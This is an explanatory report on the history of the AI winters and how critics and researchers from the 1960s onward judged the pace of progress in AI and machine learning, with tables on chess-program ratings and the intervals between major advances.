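# The pace of progress in machine learning since the AI winters, and how insiders and outsiders judge it

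## What were the AI winters, and what does "pace of progress" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science concerned with making machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as understanding language or solving problems. The field got its name in the mid-1950s, and funding for it and interest in it have repeatedly risen and fallen since then. An AI winter is a period in which both fell sharply. Historians agree that one began in the late 1980s but disagree about whether there was another in the 1970s. Interest returned in the 2010s, and so did an old argument about how fast the field is moving and whether the people who build AI systems are good judges of its pace.

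Most of the recent progress in AI has come from machine learning, the branch in which programs improve by fitting themselves to data instead of following hand-written rules. An old-fashioned spam filter uses a list of suspicious words that a programmer typed in. For a machine-learning filter, people first sort thousands of messages, and a procedure then adjusts the filter until its sorting agrees with theirs.

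The best-known machine-learning programs are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects the next. Training means adjusting the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes an early neural network, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s, which had a crude 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Today's networks have many layers and often billions of weights, but they are still trained in this way. A trained network is one kind of model, and compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

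Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For instance, a benchmark might have ten thousand photographs to label, with a point for each correct label. Once the best systems all score close to the maximum, the benchmark no longer shows which is better, and researchers call it saturated.

Machine learning was mostly a sideline during what people now call the AI winters. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the leading laboratories worked on symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols using logical rules that people wrote. Haigh found that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. So the technology that sponsors lost faith in was mostly different from the one whose pace people argue about now.

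### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "AI winter" is newer than some of the events it now describes. In 1984, when AI was attracting heavy investment, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel on the field's prospects. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. The chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case five years ahead, though he thought even a milder version unlikely. The Pentagon's big computing programme would fail, every startup would go under, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

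Of the two other panellists whom popular accounts tend to credit with the warning, only Roger Schank of Yale was alarmed. He expected large companies to set up AI groups with barely trained staff, get little from them and complain to the Secretary of Defense, and he feared a "dark ages" in which nobody did the science any more. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed the most famous commercial AI program of the day, argued nearly the opposite. He doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support and thought they would become better informed instead. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for the Pentagon's research agency, expected government money to keep flowing. The market began to collapse about three years later.

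### The cuts of 1966 to 1974

Machine translation lost its funding first. American agencies had hoped since the 1950s that computers would translate Russian scientific papers, and in 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. ALPAC (1966) saw no early prospect of useful machine translation and put government spending on it so far at $19.8 million, including $11.9 million from the armed forces. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the amount spent on research was probably nearer $12–13 million, because much of the Air Force's share seems to have paid for computer equipment.

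Hutchins holds that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, but the decline had started earlier. Nelson (1967), reporting for the journal *Science*, wrote that the agencies had already been cutting back for four or five years, and that one of the main projects, at Georgetown University, had received nothing after 1963. ALPAC's own yearly figures are less clear-cut than either account. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then jumped to just over $2 million in 1964 before dropping again. Work also continued after 1966 at the University of Texas, where a group carried on until 1975.

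The next setback came in Britain in 1973, when the Science Research Council, which paid for most university science there, published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He was scathing about the field's central ambition. Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI laboratory. Agar (2020), who worked in Lighthill's papers, makes a milder claim in *What is science for?*, that the council gave a "preliminary steer" to an apparently independent report. Nine years after the report, two reviewers recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, although the usual account is that British support for AI had collapsed.

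In the United States, the pressure came partly from Congress, which grew uneasy during the Vietnam War about the military's influence on university research. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) emphasizes the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which limited the Defense Department to research with direct military use. Haigh points instead to a 1973 law that specifically restricted the Pentagon's research agency. He notes that in the 1960s this agency, then called ARPA and later DARPA, reportedly accounted for over half of the world's spending on AI. It had given the money chiefly to MIT and Stanford, with few conditions, but now it wanted applications. After Lighthill's report, the Defense Department also convened its own panel, and money moved out of robotics, which hurt laboratories such as the Stanford Research Institute that had committed to robots.

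Many histories group these events as a "first AI winter" from 1974 to 1980. In the version in Technology's Stories, which is typical, ARPA became more realistic and began to cut funding because the pioneers could not keep their promises. Haigh thinks this winter is largely a later construction that owes more to online summaries than to scholarship. He points out that SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, the supposed depth of the winter. The parent society grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print through the 1970s. Haigh argues that the familiar story doesn't match these numbers because the cuts fell on a few famous laboratories, and people from those laboratories gave the keynotes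 and wrote the memoirs.

Both of Haigh's measures track interest, however, and a society's membership can triple while grants shrink. On funding, the National Research Council's account is closer to Haigh's than to the usual story. According to its chapter on AI, DARPA demanded more interim reports and tangible results from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford during the 1970s, but their funding did not fall much. The chapter relies on published accounts and interviews and draws little on the agencies' own files, so it can't quite settle the matter. Still, the 1970s look more like a bad decade for British AI and American robotics, in a field that kept growing, than a general winter.

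### The bust of the late 1980s

Nobody disputes that the next winter happened. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules that engineers drew from interviews with human specialists. The showpiece was XCON, John McDermott's program for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which turned customers' orders into workable computer configurations and began with 480 rules. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Startups multiplied, and some sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the favourite programming language of AI researchers.

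Governments also funded AI, largely out of fear of Japan, which had announced a national project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to its Strategic Computing programme. According to the National Research Council, total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988; excluding Strategic Computing, it rose from $57 million to $159 million.

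Going by those figures, the winter started in the market, while federal research money was still near its peak. Ordinary workstations from firms such as Sun Microsystems improved quickly and undercut the Lisp machine. Buyers of expert systems, which were meant to replace scarce experts, found they had to hire new experts to maintain the software. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its rules and the systems around them. DARPA gave up on its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned towards high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction.

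The slump was long, and when it ended depends on the measure used. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, hit bottom around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Mentions of artificial intelligence in print had fallen to less than a third of their peak by 2010 and were still falling. Haigh calls it a slump of two decades, although the Wikipedia dates he quoted in 2023 put this winter between 1987 and 1993.

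Mentions fell partly because labels changed, much as Drew McDermott had imagined. Companies kept automating decisions with encoded rules in the 1990s but called the result "business logic", and people who worked on neural networks usually described their field as machine learning or pattern recognition. A 1997 review still valued the North American market for expert systems at roughly $250 million and estimated that more than 12,000 were in use. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses, and in South Korea both funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. A fall in funding and popularity is therefore poor evidence by itself about how much researchers were getting done.

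### Four meanings of "pace"

Someone who says that AI is moving fast, or slowly, may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean how often researchers come up with a new method that later work treats as a turning point. The word "breakthrough" is ambiguous here, since people also use it for feats achieved with existing methods, such as beating a champion at a game.

"Pace of progress" may mean how quickly the best score on a benchmark rises. Scores are easy to collect, but a benchmark stops measuring progress once top scores approach the maximum. Gains on different tests are also hard to compare, since five points near the top of one may represent more or less progress than twenty points in the middle of another.

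Researchers can try to compare systems tested on different benchmarks by placing them on a common scale of ability. If enough systems have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a statistician can estimate how hard each benchmark is and how able each system is at the same time, much as an exam board compares pupils who sat different papers. The pace of progress is then the rise in estimated ability per year.

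Or they may mean effects in the world: how many people use the systems, what work the systems take over and how much money they make or save.

Speech recognition shows how far apart these can be. The decisive idea dates from the 1970s, when a group at IBM stopped trying to write down the rules of English and trained a statistical model on a huge collection of text instead. By 1984, according to Haigh, IBM had a system that could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though each sentence took a mainframe all night to process. In 1990 a small company, Dragon Systems, demonstrated continuous speech recognition on a personal computer, also with 5,000 words. Its 1997 commercial product handled 23,000 words, and by the end of that year Dragon and IBM together had sold more than 75,000 copies of their rival programs. Speech recognition reached the iPhone in 2011 with Apple's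 assistant Siri.

The great leap in ideas for speech recognition came in the 1970s, but the technology had very little effect in the world until 1997. Vocabulary size, a rough stand-in for a benchmark score, can mislead. According to the National Research Council, Dragon showed an 8,000-word system in 1988, but its users had to pause between words, whereas the 5,000-word system of 1990 could follow continuous speech. Progress can't be judged by ability on a common scale either, because nobody has a way to rank a dictation program of 1997 against, say, a chess program of the same year. Much of this work took place during an AI winter, some of it in a group at IBM that did not think of its work as AI.

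### Insiders, outsiders and critics

In this report, an insider is someone who works on AI systems. Staff of the leading AI companies and academic researchers are both insiders, but they differ in what they can see and what they stand to gain, so the report separates them where the evidence allows. An outsider judges AI without working on it, and may be a scientist in another field, a professional forecaster or a member of the public. A critic is someone who thinks progress is smaller than its promoters claim.

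The critics included insiders as well as outsiders. Lighthill was an outsider, an expert on fluids who, as John McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. But two members of the ALPAC committee, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned, and a third, Alan Perlis, was an AI researcher. Schank ran AI projects and had founded a company when he told the 1984 meeting that the field was "nowhere near the solution".

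Outsiders can be credulous, but some expect less of computers than insiders do. M. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, told the same panel about a seminar where members of the public had wildly exaggerated hopes and fears about computers. John McDermott spent his time with potential buyers, and when they discussed what a program could do for them, he was often the one who expected more.

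## How did critics and researchers judge progress at the time of the winters?

Between 1965 and 1976, several people published their reasons for thinking that AI was or was not making progress. People still use many of these arguments, and enough time has passed to check them. Machine translation is a good place to start because it had the clearest goal.

### Machine translation

John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired the committee that wrote ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966). The committee defined machine translation as a program turning a foreign text into useful English with no human translating or editing. By that standard, it concluded that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine or would soon. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people still had to correct the output. The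 corrected translations took slightly longer to produce than human translations and cost more.

The committee also had measurements from the American Institutes for Research, which had compared how well people read the same Russian documents in different English versions. In physics, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Readers of machine output that an editor had corrected were still 11% slower, and their comprehension was 13% lower. The raw output was barely readable. One program printed "onion/bow" because the Russian word can mean either, and another translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets".

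The committee printed some sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM ("TNT is produced from coal") alongside output from about ten years later, and the old sentences read better. But the 1954 text was simple or specially selected, while the later programs were translating a real article on space biology. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging". The demonstration had made the goal look close, so the next ten years of work on real text looked like a decline.

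Much of the case against machine translation was about the supply and price of human translators, not the pace of research. Even a much better program would have saved little money. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, while human contractors charged $33.

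At least one leading insider agreed about the state of machine translation at the time. Victor Yngve, who worked on it at MIT, told Pierce that it served no useful purpose without editing. He was still convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day, but he thought programs would first have to "understand" the text and that nobody knew how long that would take. The committee thought it wise to continue such research "in the name of science", and Pierce recommended $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers.

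Roger Needham of Cambridge University's Computer Laboratory gave what may be the fairest verdict on machine translation in the symposium by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. He accepted that it had failed as a technology but thought people were wrong to dismiss it as intellectually negligible. Its researchers had long recognised that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning, an idea that others were now presenting as a recent insight from AI.

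The committee was right about the near future, but Yngve was right in the long run, as free machine translation of ordinary text became an everyday service in the 2000s. Most of the programs behind it learned from huge collections of existing translations and owed much less to the hand-written grammars of the 1960s.

### Dreyfus, Papert and the charge of stagnation

A year before the committee reported, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, had accused the whole field of stagnating. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through his brother, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Paul Armer, who hired him, had expected an impartial critic. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer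 delayed the paper but eventually decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it.

Dreyfus thought game playing, problem solving and translation had all followed the same curve, with quick early success and then unexpected difficulties. He wrote that pattern recognition had not even had the easy early successes. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but chess had gone less well. A program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board in 1956. Nine years later, Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played badly on a full-sized board. He also challenged inflated claims. W. Ross Ashby, a leading authority, had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, in about 300 AD.

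Dreyfus argued that people and programs solve problems differently. A chess player notices that a rook looks vulnerable and only then works through the possible moves. Programs could work through moves, but he saw no sign that they could notice where to look first. He thought everyday problems were even harder for programs, because no programmer could list in advance every fact that might matter. Someone betting on a horse, for example, may need to know that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner.

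Hubert Dreyfus held that digital computers could manage rote association and simple formal problems, and could make limited headway with chess, but could not handle informal activities such as using ordinary language. He therefore thought success at the easy tasks was no evidence about the hard ones. He wrote that, by the field's definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. The researchers he was attacking thought instead that intelligence was a continuum and that their programs were at the low end.

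Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied in a furious memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He complained that Dreyfus had never explained how to measure progress or how much of it would prove Dreyfus wrong. He also thought Dreyfus was out of date. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While one of Dreyfus's later articles was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

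Papert had a more general explanation for why outsiders saw stagnation. He pointed out that the pioneers of aviation built whole aeroplanes and flew them, whereas the people solving the problems of supersonic airliners could do neither. Someone who judges a field only by its finished machines will miss most of the work once it has split into technical problems. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show that AI was progressing, because a field can split into technical problems without getting nearer to its goal. Papert's objection to Dreyfus was stronger. He said Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and asked what would happen if a computer had a thousand or a million times the capacity.

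Later results in chess supported Papert. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by examining an enormous number of positions. Later work on language supported him too. Dreyfus had thought that significant progress there would need an entirely different sort of machine, but today's language models run on digital computers.

Dreyfus was more accurate about rules. He had written that people usually learn informal skills from examples and then use them without consulting rules. Programs became good at ordinary language only after researchers stopped trying to write the rules down and trained neural networks on examples. Dreyfus also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer whose individual components did not have simple, easily described functions. This fairly describes a neural network,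 although Dreyfus did not make the connection.

### Perceptrons and the exclusive-or problem

Soon after defending AI against Dreyfus, Papert argued that a rival line of AI research had serious limits. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky analysed the mathematics of networks like those Frank Rosenblatt had built.

The simplest task that defeats a single-layer network is exclusive-or. The network receives two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has a single unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, the four cases require the following:

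| First input | Second input | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

If *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*. The top row requires *t* to be at least zero, so 2*t* is at least *t*, and the sum must be greater than *t*. But the bottom row requires the sum to be at most *t*, so no choice of weights works, however long the training lasts.

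An extra layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 only if both are. A final unit subtracts the second result from the first and outputs 1 if the answer is 1. When both inputs are 1, it gets 1 − 1 = 0, as it should. Researchers knew that extra layers could do this, but in 1969 they lacked a good general method for training the middle units, since a wrong final output does not show directly which of the earlier weights caused it.

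Minsky and Papert proved results about much larger problems, such as deciding whether the number of black dots in a picture is odd, which is exclusive-or with many inputs. They also judged that extending the approach to more layers would be "sterile", but they had no theorem to support this opinion.

People nevertheless came to believe that the book had shown neural networks to be a dead end. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, writing in *Social Studies of Science*, calls this the official interpretation of the debate. He attributes it to the rise of symbolic AI, which was then becoming an established field with its own funding and authorities. People who worked on the problem had considerable room to interpret the results differently. The official history changed when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

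Olazaran's account helps explain how a sound proof about one kind of network came to discredit a much larger family of networks. The book's readers weren't necessarily foolish, because in 1969 nobody could point to a many-layered network that learned well. The missing method, backpropagation, became popular in 1986. It works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, and researchers still train the leading AI systems this way. Minsky and Papert were insiders judging the work of other insiders, and their guess about extra layers now looks like the worst misjudgement in any of these disputes.

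### Lighthill's three categories

James Lighthill had no stake in that quarrel. After two months of reading about AI and talking and writing to researchers, he sorted their work into three categories in his part of the *Lighthill Report*. Category A was advanced automation, or machines that replace people for a particular purpose, such as reading printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B lay between them, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". It covered programs that imitated human abilities in some small world, such as a tabletop with coloured blocks, without doing anything useful.

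James Lighthill thought that automation and brain research had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, and that the work meant to connect them was failing. Without that connection, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field. After some 25 years of work, the best chess programs played about as well as members of an English county club. Programs did well when their programmers had supplied a lot of detailed knowledge, as with Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. General-purpose programs, in his view, had been disappointing everywhere.

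Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem gets bigger. Papert's memo illustrates this with figures for board games. If a player has about 7 legal moves per turn in checkers and 30 in chess, a program that looks *n* turns ahead, counting both players' turns, has to consider 7ⁿ sequences of moves in checkers and 30ⁿ in chess.

| Turns ahead | Sequences in checkers | Sequences in chess |
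|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 900 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 810,000 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 729,000,000 |

Looking one turn further ahead in chess multiplies the work by 30, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two turns further ahead, and one a million times faster about four. This is why Lighthill wrote that the combinatorial explosion rapidly cancelled out the benefit of more powerful computers. It also weakens Papert's point about capacity.

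The usual remedy is to consider fewer moves. If a program could pick out the 5 most plausible moves each turn, looking six turns ahead would take only 15,625 sequences, and looking twelve turns ahead would take less work than a full search of six. But it might discard the best move. AI researchers use the word "heuristics" for rules of thumb that cut down a search. Needham's example was the rule that to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh, you should go to London first, which is often sensible but sometimes wrong.

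Lighthill objected that the heuristics came from people. He argued that a chess program's modest success mainly reflected the skill of the people who had written its rules for evaluating positions, while the computer contributed speed and reliability.

McCarthy, who ran AI research at Stanford, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had heuristics to reduce it. He was just as impatient with Lighthill's praise for automatic aircraft landing, which conventional engineers had achieved without AI. Those systems had radio signals to guide them and a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. Landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it would be harder. His main objection was that Lighthill's three categories left out the purpose of AI, which was to study problem solving itself, regardless of who or what does it.

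Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, made a similar case and proposed that B should stand for "basic research". He pointed out that this work had produced programming languages used in the other two categories, and argued that nobody could yet know how far improved heuristics would limit the combinatorial explosion. Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory had the most to lose, complained that category B really meant any experimental programming without an obvious application, which put computer chess in B and robot parcel-packing in A. The boundaries can't have been very clear, because McCarthy read the same report and thought Lighthill had put chess in A.

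Other replies were friendlier to Lighthill. Needham largely agreed with him and called artificial intelligence a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed set of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, shared Lighthill's scepticism about the technology but valued AI as a way to make theories of human thought precise enough to test. Sutherland himself thought much of the British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories.

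Lighthill's overall forecast has held up better than his reputation among AI researchers might suggest. He refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, and he reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect broad systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before then. No such system appeared in that time. He also expected AI to split into specialities with stronger ties to their applications than to one another, and something like that happened after the expert-systems bust.

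His specific verdicts were worse. He said that recognising handwriting seemed "completely out of reach", but banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. He considered the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted", but in the same decade IBM's researchers found an approach that worked. He also assumed, in his argument about heuristics, that people would always have to supply them. In 2017 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, could learn by playing against itself which moves were worth considering.

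Lighthill said, with some sympathy, that neural networks might prove useful for classifying things and generalising from examples, and he classed them as part of the study of the brain. McCarthy was less encouraging. After 20 years' experience of programming machines to learn, he found it implausible that assemblies of nerve-like cells would learn much without some additional organisation.

### Criticism from within

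McCarthy ended his reply with a section called "Did We Deserve It?" and answered that the field partly did. He wrote that much of AI suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone got a computer to do something new and published a paper announcing it, often without coherently explaining how the program worked. For example, a newsletter printed the scores of computer chess games as though the players were human, when researchers needed to know why a program had missed the right move. He also wished that people who invented general schemes for intelligence would be more guarded about their hopes. He judged the field "only moderately successful" so far, but thought its progress was solid, perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences.

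Drew McDermott, who later chaired the 1984 panel on the field's prospects, was ruder. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), he placed AI on the border of respectability and therefore of "crackpottery". Among other things, he criticized how researchers named the parts of their programs. Someone who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, he argued, has assumed what needs to be proved and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. He called names like UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics", a phrase that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell used decades later in her list of fallacies about AI, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) describes.

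He also mocked researchers who point out the shortcomings of version I of a program and then behave as if they had already written version II. Ireson-Paine, who believed this was still happening 33 years later, said the habit holds back further research. It also distorts estimates of pace, because people count work as nearly finished when nobody has done it.

Dreyfus had made similar complaints. For example, he thought it absurd to describe a program that answered questions about baseball in a tiny vocabulary as an important first step towards explaining comprehension. But McDermott did not conclude that the field was near its limits. He admitted to the same faults. He closed by calling most AI workers responsible and predicting that other fields would look equally bad on inspection.

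### Did insiders and outsiders take opposite sides?

The two best-known critics, Dreyfus and Lighthill, were outsiders, and the angriest replies came from insiders whose work they had attacked. Other people's views did not divide as clearly between insiders and outsiders. Sutherland, one of the field's warmest defenders, said he was not an expert in it. Needham, also not an expert, mostly sided with Lighthill. Yngve had spent years on machine translation but shared the committee's low opinion of its usefulness at the time.

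The outsiders also got much of their evidence from insiders. Dreyfus relied heavily on Anthony Oettinger, one of the disillusioned translation researchers on Pierce's committee, and on Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who wrote that early successes had given researchers the illusion that a working system "was just around the corner". Dreyfus also quoted Newell's candid list of unsolved problems. Papert thought this unfair, because Dreyfus had taken technical difficulties that Newell and Simon reported with particular programs and declared them obstacles for all programs. Lighthill claimed that most AI workers confessed to disappointment. Sutherland answered that a visit to MIT would soon dispel that impression, so the mood a critic found may have depended on which laboratory's researchers he asked.

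These were a few outspoken people, several of them with money or reputations at stake, so their writings can't show what a typical researcher thought. The writings do suggest that insiders had an advantage in knowing what existing programs could do, but less of one in predicting which approach would succeed. In 1968 Papert could correct Dreyfus about the state of computer chess, but a year later he and Minsky dismissed the many-layered networks on which most of today's AI depends.

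## Did breakthroughs come further apart during the winters than they do now?

Backpropagation, the training method that researchers lacked in 1969, became popular in 1986. Attendance at AI conferences peaked the same year and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Many of the methods that later made AI famous date from the years in between, which suggests that breakthroughs don't depend mainly on money and enthusiasm. On two published lists, one mostly from the slump and the other from the years after it, breakthroughs come about four years apart on average, but both lists are too short to show whether the rate has changed.

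### New methods from 1986 to 2006

The table lists ten well-known advances from the twenty years after the peak. Several of the dates come from *Timeline of machine learning*, an online chronology. Nine of the advances are methods. The tenth, TD-Gammon, is a feat that Gerald Tesauro achieved by applying an existing learning method to backgammon.

| Year | Advance | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Backpropagation | Trains networks with several layers by tracing errors back to the weights that caused them |
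| 1988 | Bayesian networks | Link beliefs to evidence through probabilities and update them as evidence arrives |
| 1989 | Q-learning | Learns by trial and error how much reward each action eventually brings |
| 1989 | Convolutional networks | Scan a whole image with the same small detectors, so a shape's position matters less |
| 1990 | Boosting | Combines many rules that are slightly better than chance into an accurate one |
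| 1992 | TD-Gammon | Learned backgammon by playing against itself and rivalled the best human players |
| 1995 | Support vector machines | Separate two classes of examples with the widest possible gap |
| 1997 | Long short-term memory (LSTM) | Gives a network a memory that can hold information over a long sequence |
| 2001 | Random forests | Let many randomly varied chains of yes-or-no questions vote on the answer |
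| 2006 | Deep belief networks | Train a many-layered network one layer at a time |

In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised, a program estimates how many points each action will eventually bring. Suppose its estimate for turning left is 5 points. It turns left and gets 1 point at once, and the best action from its new position has an estimated value of 6. Future points count for slightly less, say 90%, so turning left now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The program moves its old estimate part of the way towards that number, for instance halfway, to 5.7. After enough attempts the estimates become accurate, and the program can pick the action with the highest one. In 2015 DeepMind used a version of this to play Atari video games, with a neural network producing the estimates.

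The slump may even have helped new ideas. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that AI became more varied because researchers had lost faith in the approaches that used to dominate. Judea Pearl, for example, had made his name in heuristic search before he developed Bayesian networks. But the slump also made grants harder to get and left fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers.

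However, much of the work on learning happened elsewhere. Many neural-network researchers had trained in engineering, physics or psychology, and they started their own conference in 1987, just as the market for expert systems was collapsing. By the 2010s that conference was much larger than the AAAI meeting. Some of their work was also used commercially during the slump. Bell Labs began training networks on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service in the mid-1980s, and in 1996 NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines. Support for machine learning therefore may not have fallen as far as support for "AI".

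### Chess ratings through the winter

Chess offers an unusually long record of how much better programs were getting, which a list of methods can't show. From 1984 to 2023 the Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another and published their ratings on the Elo scale that human players use. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

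The table divides the association's year-end ratings according to what was happening to attendance at AI conferences.

| Years | Conference attendance | Best program's rating | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1999 | Falling | 1,827 to 2,594 | 59 |
| 1999–2012 | Recovering | 2,594 to 3,221 | 48 |
| 2012–2023 | Above its old peak | 3,221 to 3,586 | 33 |

Chess programs improved fastest, on this scale, in the years when interest in AI was falling. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the same ratings between 1984 and 2018 and found none equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress. The largest, in 2008, equaled about four years. The association moved to faster computers that year, just as a much stronger version of the program Rybka came out. The leader's rating rose by 303 points. The average program on the list gained about 120 at that time,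 which is probably a fair estimate of how much the new computers contributed.

Faster computers account for much of the earlier progress too. The best program of 1986 ran on a 12 MHz processor and the best of 1999 on one at 450 MHz. The programmers' contribution is easier to see in periods when the association kept the same computers. From 2001 to 2007 the top rating rose by 38 points a year on unchanged hardware, and from 2008 to 2016 by only 16. The slower rise doesn't prove that programmers were getting worse, because very strong chess programs draw most of their games with each other, so an improvement near the top earns fewer points.

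The ratings also have smaller flaws. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the association lowered its whole scale several times, including by about 70 points in 1989 and by 100 in 2000, because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with people's. If it didn't adjust its older lists to match, the published figures understate how much programs improved during the winter. Our World in Data's version of the series (2026) uses figures copied by hand from a video for the years up to 2019, so a difference of a few points between versions means little.

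For most of this period the programs still relied on hand-written rules rather than machine learning. The ratings therefore don't measure how often researchers had new ideas about learning, but they do show that a widely watched AI skill improved steadily through a winter.

### The interval between breakthroughs

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, listed six famous feats in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay for the website Edge. For each feat, he worked out how old the main algorithm and dataset were.

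| Feat | Year | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet nearly matches people at labelling objects in photographs | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
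| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The gaps between the feats are 3, 8, 6, 3 and 1 years, an average of 4.2.

In *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, which Freethink reprinted, AI researcher Jack Morris chose four turning points on the way to today's language models. In 2012, AlexNet, a many-layered neural network, won an image-recognition competition. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a network design that processes each word in a passage in relation to all the others and suits training on enormous amounts of text. In 2022, OpenAI described using people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. The gaps are 5, 5 and 2 years, averaging 4.0.

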